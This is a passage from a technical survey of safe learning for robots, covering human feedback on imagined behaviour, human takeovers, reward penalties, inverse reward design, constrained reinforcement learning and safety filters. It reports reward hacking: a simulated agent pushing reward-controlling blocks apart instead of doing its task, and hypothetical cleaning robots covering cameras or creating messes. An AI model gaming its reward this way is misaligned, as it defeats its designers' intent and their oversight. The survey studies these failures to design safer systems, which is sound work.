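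Choosing between two clips only ranks them. If the arm swings a knife too close to someone in both, the person judging still has to pick one, and their answer does not record that neither was acceptable. The clips also usually come from the robot's own behaviour, so nobody can judge a danger that the robot has not yet encountered.

### Judging imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried to solve this last problem by having people judge behaviour that has never happened. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), learns a world model from recorded movements and uses it to generate imaginary sequences. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and ReQueST trains a group of neural networks to predict the labels. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions,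 ReQueST uses the world model to plan actions that the networks rate highly.

Random sequences would rarely show anything dangerous, so ReQueST generates four particular kinds:

- sequences on which the networks disagree most
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, so that the person sees plenty of unsafe states
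- sequences that differ as much as possible from those already labelled

In a car-racing game, leaving out the low-reward sequences hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind.

The clearest safety test was a navigation task in which a point had to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. The point started far from the trap in training but near it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared it with two baselines that collected labels by moving around the training environment. One moved at random, and the other pursued the highest predicted reward, an approach adapted from Christiano's work. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and they failed in 75% of test runs.

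The test favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues deliberately put the trap where the baselines would rarely find it, and when they tested the methods from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. They also gave ReQueST a hand-written model of movement instead of a learned one, and used a program that knew the right answers in place of human labellers. In the racing game, the world model was learned from random driving, which can itself lead to unsafe states.

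*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used real people and a more complicated simulated world. The program saw a 3D arena in first person and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate. It could fall off the edge in one version of the arena, and in another it had to avoid touching two red blocks that controlled its reward.

The team hired 20 contractors, who each spent eight hours exploring the arenas while trying to stay safe. It trained the world model on their 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames. Labelling took much less time. Contractors watched imaginary clips and drew a curve for each, showing how well the program was doing from moment to moment, with the lowest possible score near an edge or a block. They drew 500 curves for random clips in eight hours, then 200 for clips with especially high or low predicted rewards in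 another two. Together the curves supplied about 25,000 reward values.

In the arena with the cliff edge, a standard reinforcement learning program fell off more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to stay on. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them slips by the contractors. ReQueST collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard program collected all three. A program that moved at random collected one and fell off in about half its runs.

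In the arena with blocks, the standard program learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value. It barely attempted the real task. Only ReQueST could do the task there, though it had more unsafe events than at the cliff edge because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

These results show that a program can learn to avoid a danger that people recognise on sight, without anyone defining it in code. But the method would need much more work before it could run a kitchen robot. Each 15-second run took about 15 minutes to compute on 50 machines, which is 60 times slower than real time. The world model was not accurate enough to check the finished program before use. The team also chose some settings by testing the program in the environment it was supposed to enter safely. Rahtz and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether similar amounts of data would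 be enough for a real task such as loading a dishwasher.

### Takeovers on real robots

On real robots, researchers have more often used takeovers, in which a person watches the robot and takes control when it does badly. This is a practical form of DAgger, in which the robot gets into states through its own actions and the person shows it how to get out of them. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues used human intervention to block unsafe actions during training, but most later work uses takeovers to help robots learn a task faster.

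*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a prominent example built for robot arms that assemble things. An operator first steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier that gives a reward only when it classifies the task as complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. When it gets stuck or is heading for a state it cannot recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse for a few steps, then hands back control. The robot learns equally from the human data and its own practice, and needs less help as it improves.

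The HIL-SERL policies succeeded in every trial of every task, including inserting memory cards and assembling a car dashboard. Behaviour cloning with the same amount of human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, and only 2% of the time at fitting a timing belt. The HIL-SERL policies were also 1.8 times as fast as the behaviour cloning ones. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt took six.

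This is impressive evidence of task success, but Luo and colleagues did not test safety around people. They report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and they say a low-level controller made random actions safe enough to try. The learned policy therefore depended on the kind of engineered limit that factories already use.

The reward also does not depend on why the operator took over. An intervention to straighten a memory card enters the data the same way as one to stop the arm from hitting somebody's hand. In both cases the robot learns that the operator's actions led to a finished task. If it later finds a path close to the hand that finishes the task sooner, the reward favours that path.

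In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence applied takeovers to a much larger model, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with an expert who can take over, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The predictions show which recorded actions went better than expected, and the VLA learns to tell these from the rest and to produce them. The method counts all human corrections as good, on the assumption that experts always correct well.

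With this training, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. On some of the hardest tasks, successful completions per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. Amin and colleagues do not think corrections alone would have achieved this. They explain that a person taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that even experts' corrections vary in quality and cannot improve subtle things such as overall speed.

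Amin and colleagues evaluated the robot by its success rate and completions per hour. Some of their success criteria overlap with safety, since an espresso counts only if the robot finishes within 200 seconds without critical mistakes such as spilling the coffee. But the reward subtracts 1 for each step and the same large amount for any failed attempt. If the training labels follow the same criteria, the reward penalizes scalding a customer no more than serving the coffee late. A CMDP would let the designers limit harm separately from the reward.

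*BEE* (2026) aims to learn more from each takeover, using a model that predicts how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent such corrections are in each direction. Its policies succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods. *BEE* treats corrections as evidence about a "constraint", but this constraint is meant to guide the robot through steps where an error of a few millimetres ruins the task, not to define harm to a person.

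*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) combines human takeovers with a world model, and measures success and the share of steps under human control. *ReF-HIL* (2026) adds execution efficiency to these measures.

The share of steps under human control is a poor measure of safety. It falls as the supervisor finds less to correct, but most of these corrections concern clumsy assembly, and a single step of human control could have prevented an injury. The share also falls if the supervisor stops paying attention. A useful safety measure would count contacts and near misses and record the reason for each takeover.

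### What careful demonstrations leave out

Much of this work rests on the hope that copying careful people will produce careful robots. This is quite plausible for ordinary habits. If everyone in the recordings puts knives into the dishwasher blade-down, a cloned policy will probably do the same, even if no engineer ever considered the hazard.

But careful people rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain hardly any near misses. Someone who never lets a glass tip over does not show how to catch one. The recordings also do not show where danger begins. If everyone carries knives at least 50 centimetres from other people, the data fit a danger zone of 45 centimetres as well as one of 5. And if a knife slips once in 10,000 loads, a set of 1,000 demonstrations has only about a 10% chance of including a slip.

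Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that progress on VLA safety has been slow partly because there is too little accurate data on failures and near misses during contact.

The recordings may also leave out why a person took a precaution. For example, a cook who hears a child coming may move a pan to the back of the stove. A robot without a microphone sees only that people sometimes move pans, so it cannot learn when to move them.

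The ReQueST experiments suggest that a robot does not need recordings of accidents. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and retrained the system from scratch, which made no significant difference to how safely it behaved in use. Careful demonstrations were enough for the system to learn how the world worked, but it still learned what to avoid from the contractors, who gave low scores to imaginary clips in which it came too close to an edge or a block.

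That approach may fail when there are almost no intermediate states between safe and unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the robot opens its grip. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that what the robot learns carries over to porcelain. A team could use a dummy in place of a toddler near the robot, but it would be a less similar substitute.

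Defenders of learning from people can reply that takeovers supply what careful demonstrations lack. Each one records a state that worried the supervisor, followed by a way out of it. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions a method called RaC that learns to recover directly from such corrections. The reply is a good one for hazards that develop slowly and visibly. A robot trained on fifty rescues of a tilting glass will have learned much more about tilting glasses than one trained only on demonstrations where the glass was held steady.

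Takeovers show less precisely where danger begins. If the arm is moving at 0.5 metres a second and the supervisor needs 0.7 seconds to react, it travels another 35 centimetres before they gain control, so the danger appears in the recording to begin 35 centimetres late. The supervisor's corrections may also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people find it difficult to take over a humanoid smoothly because they have to control its whole body and its hands. A policy that treats their corrections as expert examples can learn their hesitation and mistakes. *ROVE* instead trains a network to estimate how good each recorded action was, including the human ones.

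Supervisors can correct only what they notice. Badly stacked glasses may look fine until someone opens the cupboard, so nobody takes over, and a robot that treats this as approval will keep stacking them that way.

Above all, the method needs a person to supervise the robot. The 12 individual tasks in HIL-SERL took almost 24 hours of training, or about two hours each. At that rate, a robot that learned a hundred household skills separately would need about 200 hours of practice, most of it under supervision. In a kitchen, the obvious person to supervise is the one cooking, who is already busy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) aims to reduce the burden with a second program that decides when to intervene and when to return control. In its experiments, a person could still override the robot at any time, as a separate safety measure.

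## Penalties in the reward and constrained reinforcement learning (from 2016)

A robot needs less supervision if its reward already discourages harm. The simplest way to do this is to subtract points whenever the robot's arm hits someone. Hitting a person is so much worse than finishing a task slowly that it justifies a very large penalty, but a short calculation shows why even that may not be enough.

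### How large a penalty?

Suppose the kitchen arm earns 10 points for putting away a stack of plates and loses 1 point for every second it takes. A fast policy finishes in 4 seconds and hits the person with probability 0.02. A slow policy takes 9 seconds and hits the person with probability 0.001. The arm can also decline the task and stand still, which earns 0 and hits nobody. If each hit costs P points, the expected returns are

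fast: 6 − 0.02P

slow: 1 − 0.001P

standing still: 0

| Penalty per hit | Fast | Slow | Standing still | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | Fast |
| 500 | −4 | 0.5 | 0 | Slow |
| 2,000 | −34 | −1 | 0 | Standing still |

The designer presumably wants the slow policy. It scores higher than the fast one only if 0.019P is more than 5, which means a penalty above about 263. It scores higher than standing still, which leaves the plates in the dishwasher, only if the penalty is below 1,000.

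Anyone who knew the times and probabilities could choose a penalty within this range, but the designer has to choose before training, when neither policy exists. In a quieter kitchen, where both policies hit the person a tenth as often, the range shifts to about 2,630 to 10,000, which does not overlap with the first range. If the slow policy took 9.8 seconds instead of 9, no penalty would select it, because the penalty would have to be above 305 for the slow policy to beat the fast one and below 200 for it to beat standing still.

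The penalty sets how many seconds of delay are as bad as one blow. If a designer really considers one blow as bad as 2,000 seconds of delay, then standing still is correct and the arm should not be doing this job. But the designer would be guessing at that number, and it is probably easier to say how often a blow would be tolerable.

The same sensitivity appears when neural networks do the learning. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while penalising it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned a high reward but incurred very large penalties. With a weight of 5, it incurred few penalties but never learned to earn any reward. Early in training, a robot is penalised for almost everything it tries, so a heavy penalty may teach it to stop trying before it finds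 a safe way to do the task.

### Side effects and loopholes

Even a penalty of the right size covers only the harm the designer thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption.

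Amodei and colleagues argue that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else. A robot maximizing that reward might do a lot of damage for a tiny gain in its task.

A related problem is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could cover its camera, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans up could make more of them. A penalty for contact can fail in a similar way. If the arm senses contact only at the gripper, a blow from its elbow incurs no penalty.

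Penalising all changes to the surroundings would avoid having to list the bad ones. The simplest version penalises any difference between the room now and the room at the start, but this also gives the robot a reason to prevent changes by other people, such as a cook moving a pan. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

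"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also considered penalising the robot for getting into a position where it could easily do harm, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. A naive version can backfire, because a robot could reduce its power to break a vase later by breaking it now. Kitchen tasks also require the robot to change things, so somebody would still have to define a measure under which moving a plate to its shelf counts as a small change and moving a knife to the floor counts as a large one.

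### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers will make such mistakes. It proposes that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths rather than over grass. The designer, Alice, tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, and it works well. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not penalise. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through. But a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so the robot cannot infer from her choice of reward whether she minds lava.

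Inverse reward design makes this argument precise. Let π_written be the policy that the written reward produces in the training environment. The method assumes that the designer chose the written reward with probability

P(r_written | r_true) ∝ e^(β J(π_written, r_true))

The exponent contains that policy's expected return under the true reward, which captures what the designer wanted. A written reward is therefore likely if it leads to behaviour in training that the designer would approve of. The number β represents the designer's assumed skill at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

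The exact calculation is intractable because it involves every reward that the designer could have written. One approximation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried uses inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave under the written reward on the training maps, treats this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers the intended reward from those demonstrations.

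The result is a collection of plausible rewards whose values for dirt and for grass vary little, but whose values for lava vary widely. The robot then chooses the path with the best worst-case score across the collection. If some of these rewards penalise lava heavily, the robot goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots using the method entered lava less often than those that took the reward literally, even when the designer had provided no way to recognise lava and the robot saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. Inverse reward design had to infer the reward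 from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw numbers, so it was harder to find a reward that fitted the behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

This approach could help with some of the hazards an engineer overlooks. If a designer tests a kitchen arm only around adults, a reward with no term for toddlers is compatible with a true reward that penalises going near them, so the arm should be careful when a toddler appears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, and suggest that it should ask the designer instead. But a kitchen is full of harmless new objects, and an arm that treated every new mug as a possible hazard would have to ask many questions.

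The tests also involved no human designers. Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it cannot penalise a hazard that those features don't represent.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) is a practical extension of *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers write a separate reward for each training environment, instead of the usual single reward that has to work in all of them. A probabilistic model similar to the one in the earlier paper then combines these rewards into an estimate of the true one. Each reward is easier to write, but the designer still has to think of the environments.

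### Letting the program set the penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning deals with a narrower problem. It takes the cost function c and the limit d as given and finds the size of the penalty automatically. It is based on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which was well studied long before 2016. According to Achiam and colleagues, linear programming can solve small CMDPs with known dynamics, but there were no good methods for large problems such as controlling a robot.

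The *Lagrangian method*, which takes its name from a classical technique for optimisation under constraints, replaces the fixed penalty with an adjustable one called the multiplier, λ. The policy tries to maximise

J(π, r) − λ (J(π, c) − d)

while the multiplier moves in the direction that makes this quantity smaller. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy many times and estimate its expected cost, J(π, c).
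2. Update the multiplier to λ + α(J(π, c) − d), or to zero if the result is negative. It rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The number α sets how fast it moves.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with λ as the penalty for each unit of cost.

Suppose the designer of the kitchen arm allows 0.005 hits per task, or one hit in 200 tasks. Let λ start at zero and α be 1,000, and suppose for simplicity that the arm switches to the best policy after every update. At first there is no penalty, so the arm uses the fast policy. Its cost of 0.02 exceeds the limit by 0.015, so the multiplier rises by 15 each round. After 18 rounds it reaches 270, which is above the threshold of 263, and the arm switches to the slow policy. The cost is now 0.004 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 4 each round. After two more rounds the multiplier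 is 262, and the arm switches back to the fast policy.

The program has found the bottom of the range that the designer could not have known in advance. The penalty then stays near that value, rising by 15 in each fast round and falling by 4 in each slow one. A real neural network changes more gradually, but similar swings occur in practice.

The method also responds to harm only after it has occurred. With 1,000 tasks per round, the arm hits somebody about 360 times before it first slows down. That hardly matters in simulation, but it rules out training this way next to a person.

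### Keeping each update within the limit

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit. Before each update, their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), predicts how a change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then looks for the change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit, so it does not have to wait for a multiplier to adjust.

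The predictions use data from the current policy, so they are reliable only for policies that behave similarly. CPO therefore keeps each update inside a *trust region*, which limits the average difference between the new policy's choices and the old one's to a small amount, δ. If the current policy already exceeds the limit on cost and no update inside the trust region would bring it back within that limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost fastest.

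This comes with a guarantee. After an update, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. The second term shrinks with the size of the step, but it can be very large. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it comes to about 14. For an arm that may cause 0.005 hits per task, a promise of no more than 14 is worthless. The bound describes the worst case, however, and CPO did far better than that in experiments.

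Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in simulation on a point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In one task the robots ran in circles without leaving a safe area, and in another they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit almost throughout training. A version of the Lagrangian method usually ended up within the limit but overshot it during training. In one case, this happened when the four-legged robot suddenly learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented the overshoot for the point, but could substantially reduce its reward.

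CPO is complicated to run because each update requires an approximate calculation with a very large matrix. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) describes a simpler successor that avoids the matrix and performed better on simulated control tasks.

### What an average allows

Both methods aim at the same target, a limit on expected cost. With a limit of 0.005, the best policy for the kitchen arm is a mixture. If it is fast in a fraction p of tasks and slow in the rest, its expected number of hits is

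0.02p + 0.001(1 − p)

This equals 0.005 when p is 4/19, or about 21%. The arm would therefore rush roughly one task in five, and those tasks would cause 84% of the hits. The algorithm is correct to choose this mixture, because the policy with the highest reward uses the whole allowance, and being slow every time would cause only 0.001 hits per task.

The limit also does not control how the risk is divided among people. Suppose five people use the kitchen equally often, and the arm is always fast around one of them and slow around the other four. The expected number of hits is 0.0048 per task, which satisfies the constraint, but one person faces four times the permitted risk. A designer could set a separate limit for each person, but would first have to notice the problem.

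Lowering d reduces all of these risks. At 0.001, the arm always moves slowly. Below that, it has to skip some tasks, because it sometimes hits the person even when moving slowly, and at zero it never moves. A stricter limit is therefore useful only if the robot can learn a better policy than these three, such as one that slows down only when someone is near.

### Safety Gym

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safety during training. They argued that robots should never injure people while exploring, and expected more training to move into the real world because human behaviour is hard to simulate. OpenAI, where they worked, described the appeal of constraints as "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs" (quoted by the publisher Packt).

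OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of 18 simulated environments in which robots earn reward for a task and incur costs for things such as running into clutter. It is meant for comparing how well algorithms avoid these costs while they are still learning. This matters because two algorithms can produce equally careful robots after very different numbers of accidents.

Safety Gym gave researchers a common test and exposed limits in CPO. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, existing methods easily solved the simplest environments but not the hardest. None of the methods tested could learn without violations, because they learned which actions were unsafe by taking them. Safety Gym adds 1 to a counter for each unsafe action, so it could measure these actions without harming anyone.

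The Lagrangian method from those tests remains a common baseline, but recent results show that policies trained with it can far exceed the cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used it to train simulated cars with a cost limit of 25 per drive. In the densest traffic, 39.2% of test drives exceeded the limit and 31.6% exceeded 100, four times the limit. Those 31.6% alone put the average cost above 31, so the policies did not satisfy even the constraint on expected cost.

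This is difficult partly because the simulator records a cost only when the car hits something. A car heading for a barrier receives no warning, although the program can gradually learn which earlier states tend to lead to collisions. Tetteh and Fleming also warn against judging safety by cost alone. In a simulated car race, none of the policies they evaluated completed the route, and those with lower costs had mostly just driven less far.

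### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The model had already learned household tasks from demonstrations in simulation. It receives images from two cameras and a written instruction, and chooses among 20 actions, such as moving forward 20 centimetres or picking something up. The team trained it further in the AI2-THOR home simulator, with 150,000 computer-generated interiors and a library of 800,000 objects.

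The costs come from five rules that the team wrote as short programs:

- *Corners*: the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- *Blind spots*: it collides with an object that it saw earlier but that is now out of view.
- *Fragile collections*: it disturbs objects in a dense cluster.
- *Critical points*: it topples something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
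- *Dangerous equipment*: it touches an item on a list that includes gas, handsaws and grenades.

Each violation added 1 to the cost, and the limit on the cost was 20% of FLaRe's. FLaRe is a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning for task success alone. The table compares the results with those of FLaRe and of a version of FLaRe with the costs subtracted from its reward as a fixed penalty. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run.

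| Task | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

The constraint reduced total violations by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, and the success rate rose by 3.85% in relative terms, or about three percentage points. The team also tried several other fixed penalties, but none that kept to the same limit achieved as high a success rate. This is good evidence that an adjustable multiplier works better than guessing a fixed penalty, even for a large model that acts on camera images.

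The constrained model also committed fewer violations when it failed. In specially built scenes where hardly any run could succeed, it averaged 2.20 violations per run and tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop. FLaRe averaged 71.68, often because it bumped into things repeatedly.

But a limit set relative to a poor baseline can be generous. On the fetching task, the constrained model met its target with about eight violations per run. Like its predecessors, it also learned by making mistakes. The cost usually fell below the limit only after about a million training steps. A run lasts at most 600 steps, so that is at least 1,700 runs and several thousand violations.

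The single total also hides differences between hazards. In a breakdown by rule, collisions in corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's violations, and the constrained model had far fewer of both. But contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per run. These events are rare enough that the increase may be due to chance. Still, if bumping into a door has the same cost as touching a hot stove, training will concentrate on preventing collisions with doors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their costs ignore severity, which they say depends heavily on context.

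How often the model breaks the rules also depends on the scenes it trained in. Training in simplified one-room scenes without the hazardous arrangements raised violations on the object-finding task from 1.9 to 5.0 per run. The rules and the training method were the same, but the robot had fewer chances to break the rules during training.

Zhang and colleagues report that the model's safer behaviour extends to rules it was never trained on. They had GPT-4, a language model, examine recordings of unsafe behaviour and propose five new categories of violation, including collisions with walls and objects that fall. The model had 0.53 of these violations per run, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original rules already covered 95% to 100% of the violations in the new categories, so the result provides little evidence about hazards of a truly different kind.

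None of the five rules mentions a person. The evidence from outside the simulator is a demonstration in which a two-armed robot picked up an object and avoided obstacles, with no count of collisions. Zhang and colleagues call the reliance on simulation a primary limitation.

Critics mainly question how strictly the method enforces its constraints. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training makes safety a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce boundaries once the robot is in use. It instead proposes a safety filter that checks each action. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, add that the multipliers tend to oscillate. These objections are fair, since the multiplier affects only training.

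Fixed penalties also remain in use. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy that adjusts a VLA's movements to avoid obstacles. Its reward subtracts a weighted penalty for each collision, and the weights change between stages of training. In six simulated settings, the robot collided in 8% to 34% of runs, compared with 59% to 93% for one of the unmodified VLAs. The penalty clearly helped, but collision rates of 8% to 34% would be unacceptable if the obstacles were people.

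### Where the cost comes from

Better enforcement would not change what the five rules cover. The rules also rely on information that only a simulator can provide. To find precariously placed objects, the program gives every object in the scene a slight push, records which ones move, and puts them all back, which a robot cannot do with the glasses in a real kitchen.

*SafeDojo* criticises earlier constrained methods for usually relying on costs defined in advance. It trains a vision-language-action model (VLA) on costs that a video world model predicts from the robot's planned actions, so the robot can account for harm several steps ahead. Such a predictor still needs some source for what counts as costly.

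If the kitchen arm had learned under the *SafeVLA* rules, it would avoid knocking a knife off the counter. It could still carry that knife within a centimetre of the cook's arm, because no rule assigns a cost to that. Raising the multiplier would not help, because the cost it multiplies is zero.

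## Filters that override a learned controller (from 2017)

Constrained reinforcement learning is meant to make the policy itself safe, but nothing checks the policy's actions once training ends. A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors and replaces any proposed action that could lead to harm, leaving the training unchanged. The policy can then learn anything, from any reward, as long as the filter replaces unsafe actions in time. A controller that enforces the speed limits of ISO/TS 15066 is a simple safety filter.

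Learning robots used to rely on cruder safeguards. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) mentions a pilot ready to take over a helicopter, an empty test track for a car and a safety net around a quadrotor drone. Fisac and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would work with any learning algorithm and interfere only when necessary.

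### When braking comes too late

The designer of a filter starts with a *failure set*, the states in which the harm has already happened. For an arm moving straight towards a person who is standing still, the simplest failure set is all the states in which the arm is touching the person. The filter has to intervene before contact, while the arm still has room to stop.

An arm moving at speed v with a maximum deceleration of a travels at least v²/(2a) before it stops. At 1 metre a second, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², that is 0.25 metres. If the arm is moving toward a person at that speed and is less than 0.25 metres away, it can no longer stop before touching them. The states from which contact is unavoidable, together with the failure set, form the *backward reachable tube*. According to Qadri and colleagues, a program that infers a constraint from demonstrations tends to recover this tube.

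The tube widens as the arm moves faster. It extends 6 centimetres from the person at 0.5 metres a second and 1 metre at 2 metres a second. A fixed distance is therefore too short for a fast arm or needlessly long for a slow one.

### A game against the worst case

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* accounts for people's movements by treating safety as a game between two players. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain that one player controls the robot and steers it away from the failure set. The other controls whatever the robot cannot, such as a gust of wind or another vehicle, and tries to push the robot into that set. The second player can respond instantly to each of the robot's moves, which gives it an advantage. A robot that can stay safe against a perfect opponent can also stay safe around people in a kitchen, who are not trying to be hit, as long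 as they move within the same limits.

The calculation needs a margin ℓ(s), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. The distance to the person is a common choice. The *value function* V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state s onwards if both players play perfectly. If time advances in steps, it satisfies

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max_a min_d V(s′) }

where a is the robot's action, d is the opponent's and s′ is the state that follows. The value of a state is either its present margin or the best value that the robot can secure for the next state, whichever is lower.

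If V is positive, the robot can avoid failure whatever the opponent does, but if V is negative, the opponent can force a failure and the state is in the tube. For the arm and the motionless person, V is x − v²/(2a), where x is the distance between them. At 1 metre a second, V is 0.75 at a distance of 1 metre and −0.05 at 20 centimetres. The filter of Fisac and colleagues lets the learned policy act while V is positive. Otherwise, it takes the action that raises V fastest in the worst case.

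How the designer defines failure can determine whether the arm can win the game. A person who may walk anywhere can eventually reach an arm bolted to the counter, so the arm loses from every state if any contact counts as failure. If only contact with a moving arm counts, the arm can win by stopping in time. The tube then extends as far as the standards' separation distance without its allowances for reaction time and sensing errors.

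Calculating V for a whole robot is much harder. The traditional method calculates it at every point of a grid that covers all possible states, and Bansal and colleagues warn that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid values per variable, distance and speed require 10,000 points. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, which require 10²⁸ points, even without any variables for the person. Engineers can sometimes split the problem into smaller ones, and many newer methods train a neural network to approximate V.

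Fisac and colleagues tested their filter on a quadrotor that learned by reinforcement learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The filter modeled the drone simply as a point mass, yet the drone never crashed while learning. It was difficult to choose the strongest disturbance the filter should allow for, because a high limit shrinks the set of safe states and leaves little room to learn, but the safety guarantee fails if the real disturbance exceeds the limit. The team therefore estimated the limit from flight data and made the filter step in early whenever the drone's movements contradicted the model. When they switched on a fan that was new to the drone, it retreated. Without the early intervention, the same disturbance could drive it into the ground even with a filter running.

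### Barrier functions and shields

The filter for the quadrotor does nothing until the drone reaches the edge of the safe set, then takes over completely. A *control barrier function* intervenes more gradually. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a set if h never decreases on the boundary. A control barrier function extends this condition to the interior:

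dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. h may fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly close to it, and not at all on it.

Suppose a designer draws a 10-centimetre zone around the cook's hand, lets h be the gripper's distance from the zone in metres, and sets α(h) = 2h. If the hand is still, the gripper may approach at no more than 2h metres a second. That is 1 metre a second from half a metre away and 0.2 from 10 centimetres away. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

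minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖² over all commands u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The filter looks for the allowed command nearest to the policy's own, so a command that is already allowed passes unchanged. If the policy commands the robot to move towards the hand at 0.8 metres a second from 10 centimetres away, the filter reduces that speed to 0.2 metres a second and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

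This problem is easy to solve, but it is hard to find a valid h, because every state must have at least one action that meets the condition. To keep to the limit of 2h, an arm moving at 1 metre a second has to slow down at 2 m/s², the most the brakes in the earlier example can provide. At 1.5 metres a second it would need 3 m/s², and the guarantee would fail. The guarantee can also fail when the hand moves. If the hand comes towards the gripper at 1.6 metres a second when h is half a metre, the arm must retreat at 0.6 metres a second to meet the condition, which it cannot do with a wall behind it.

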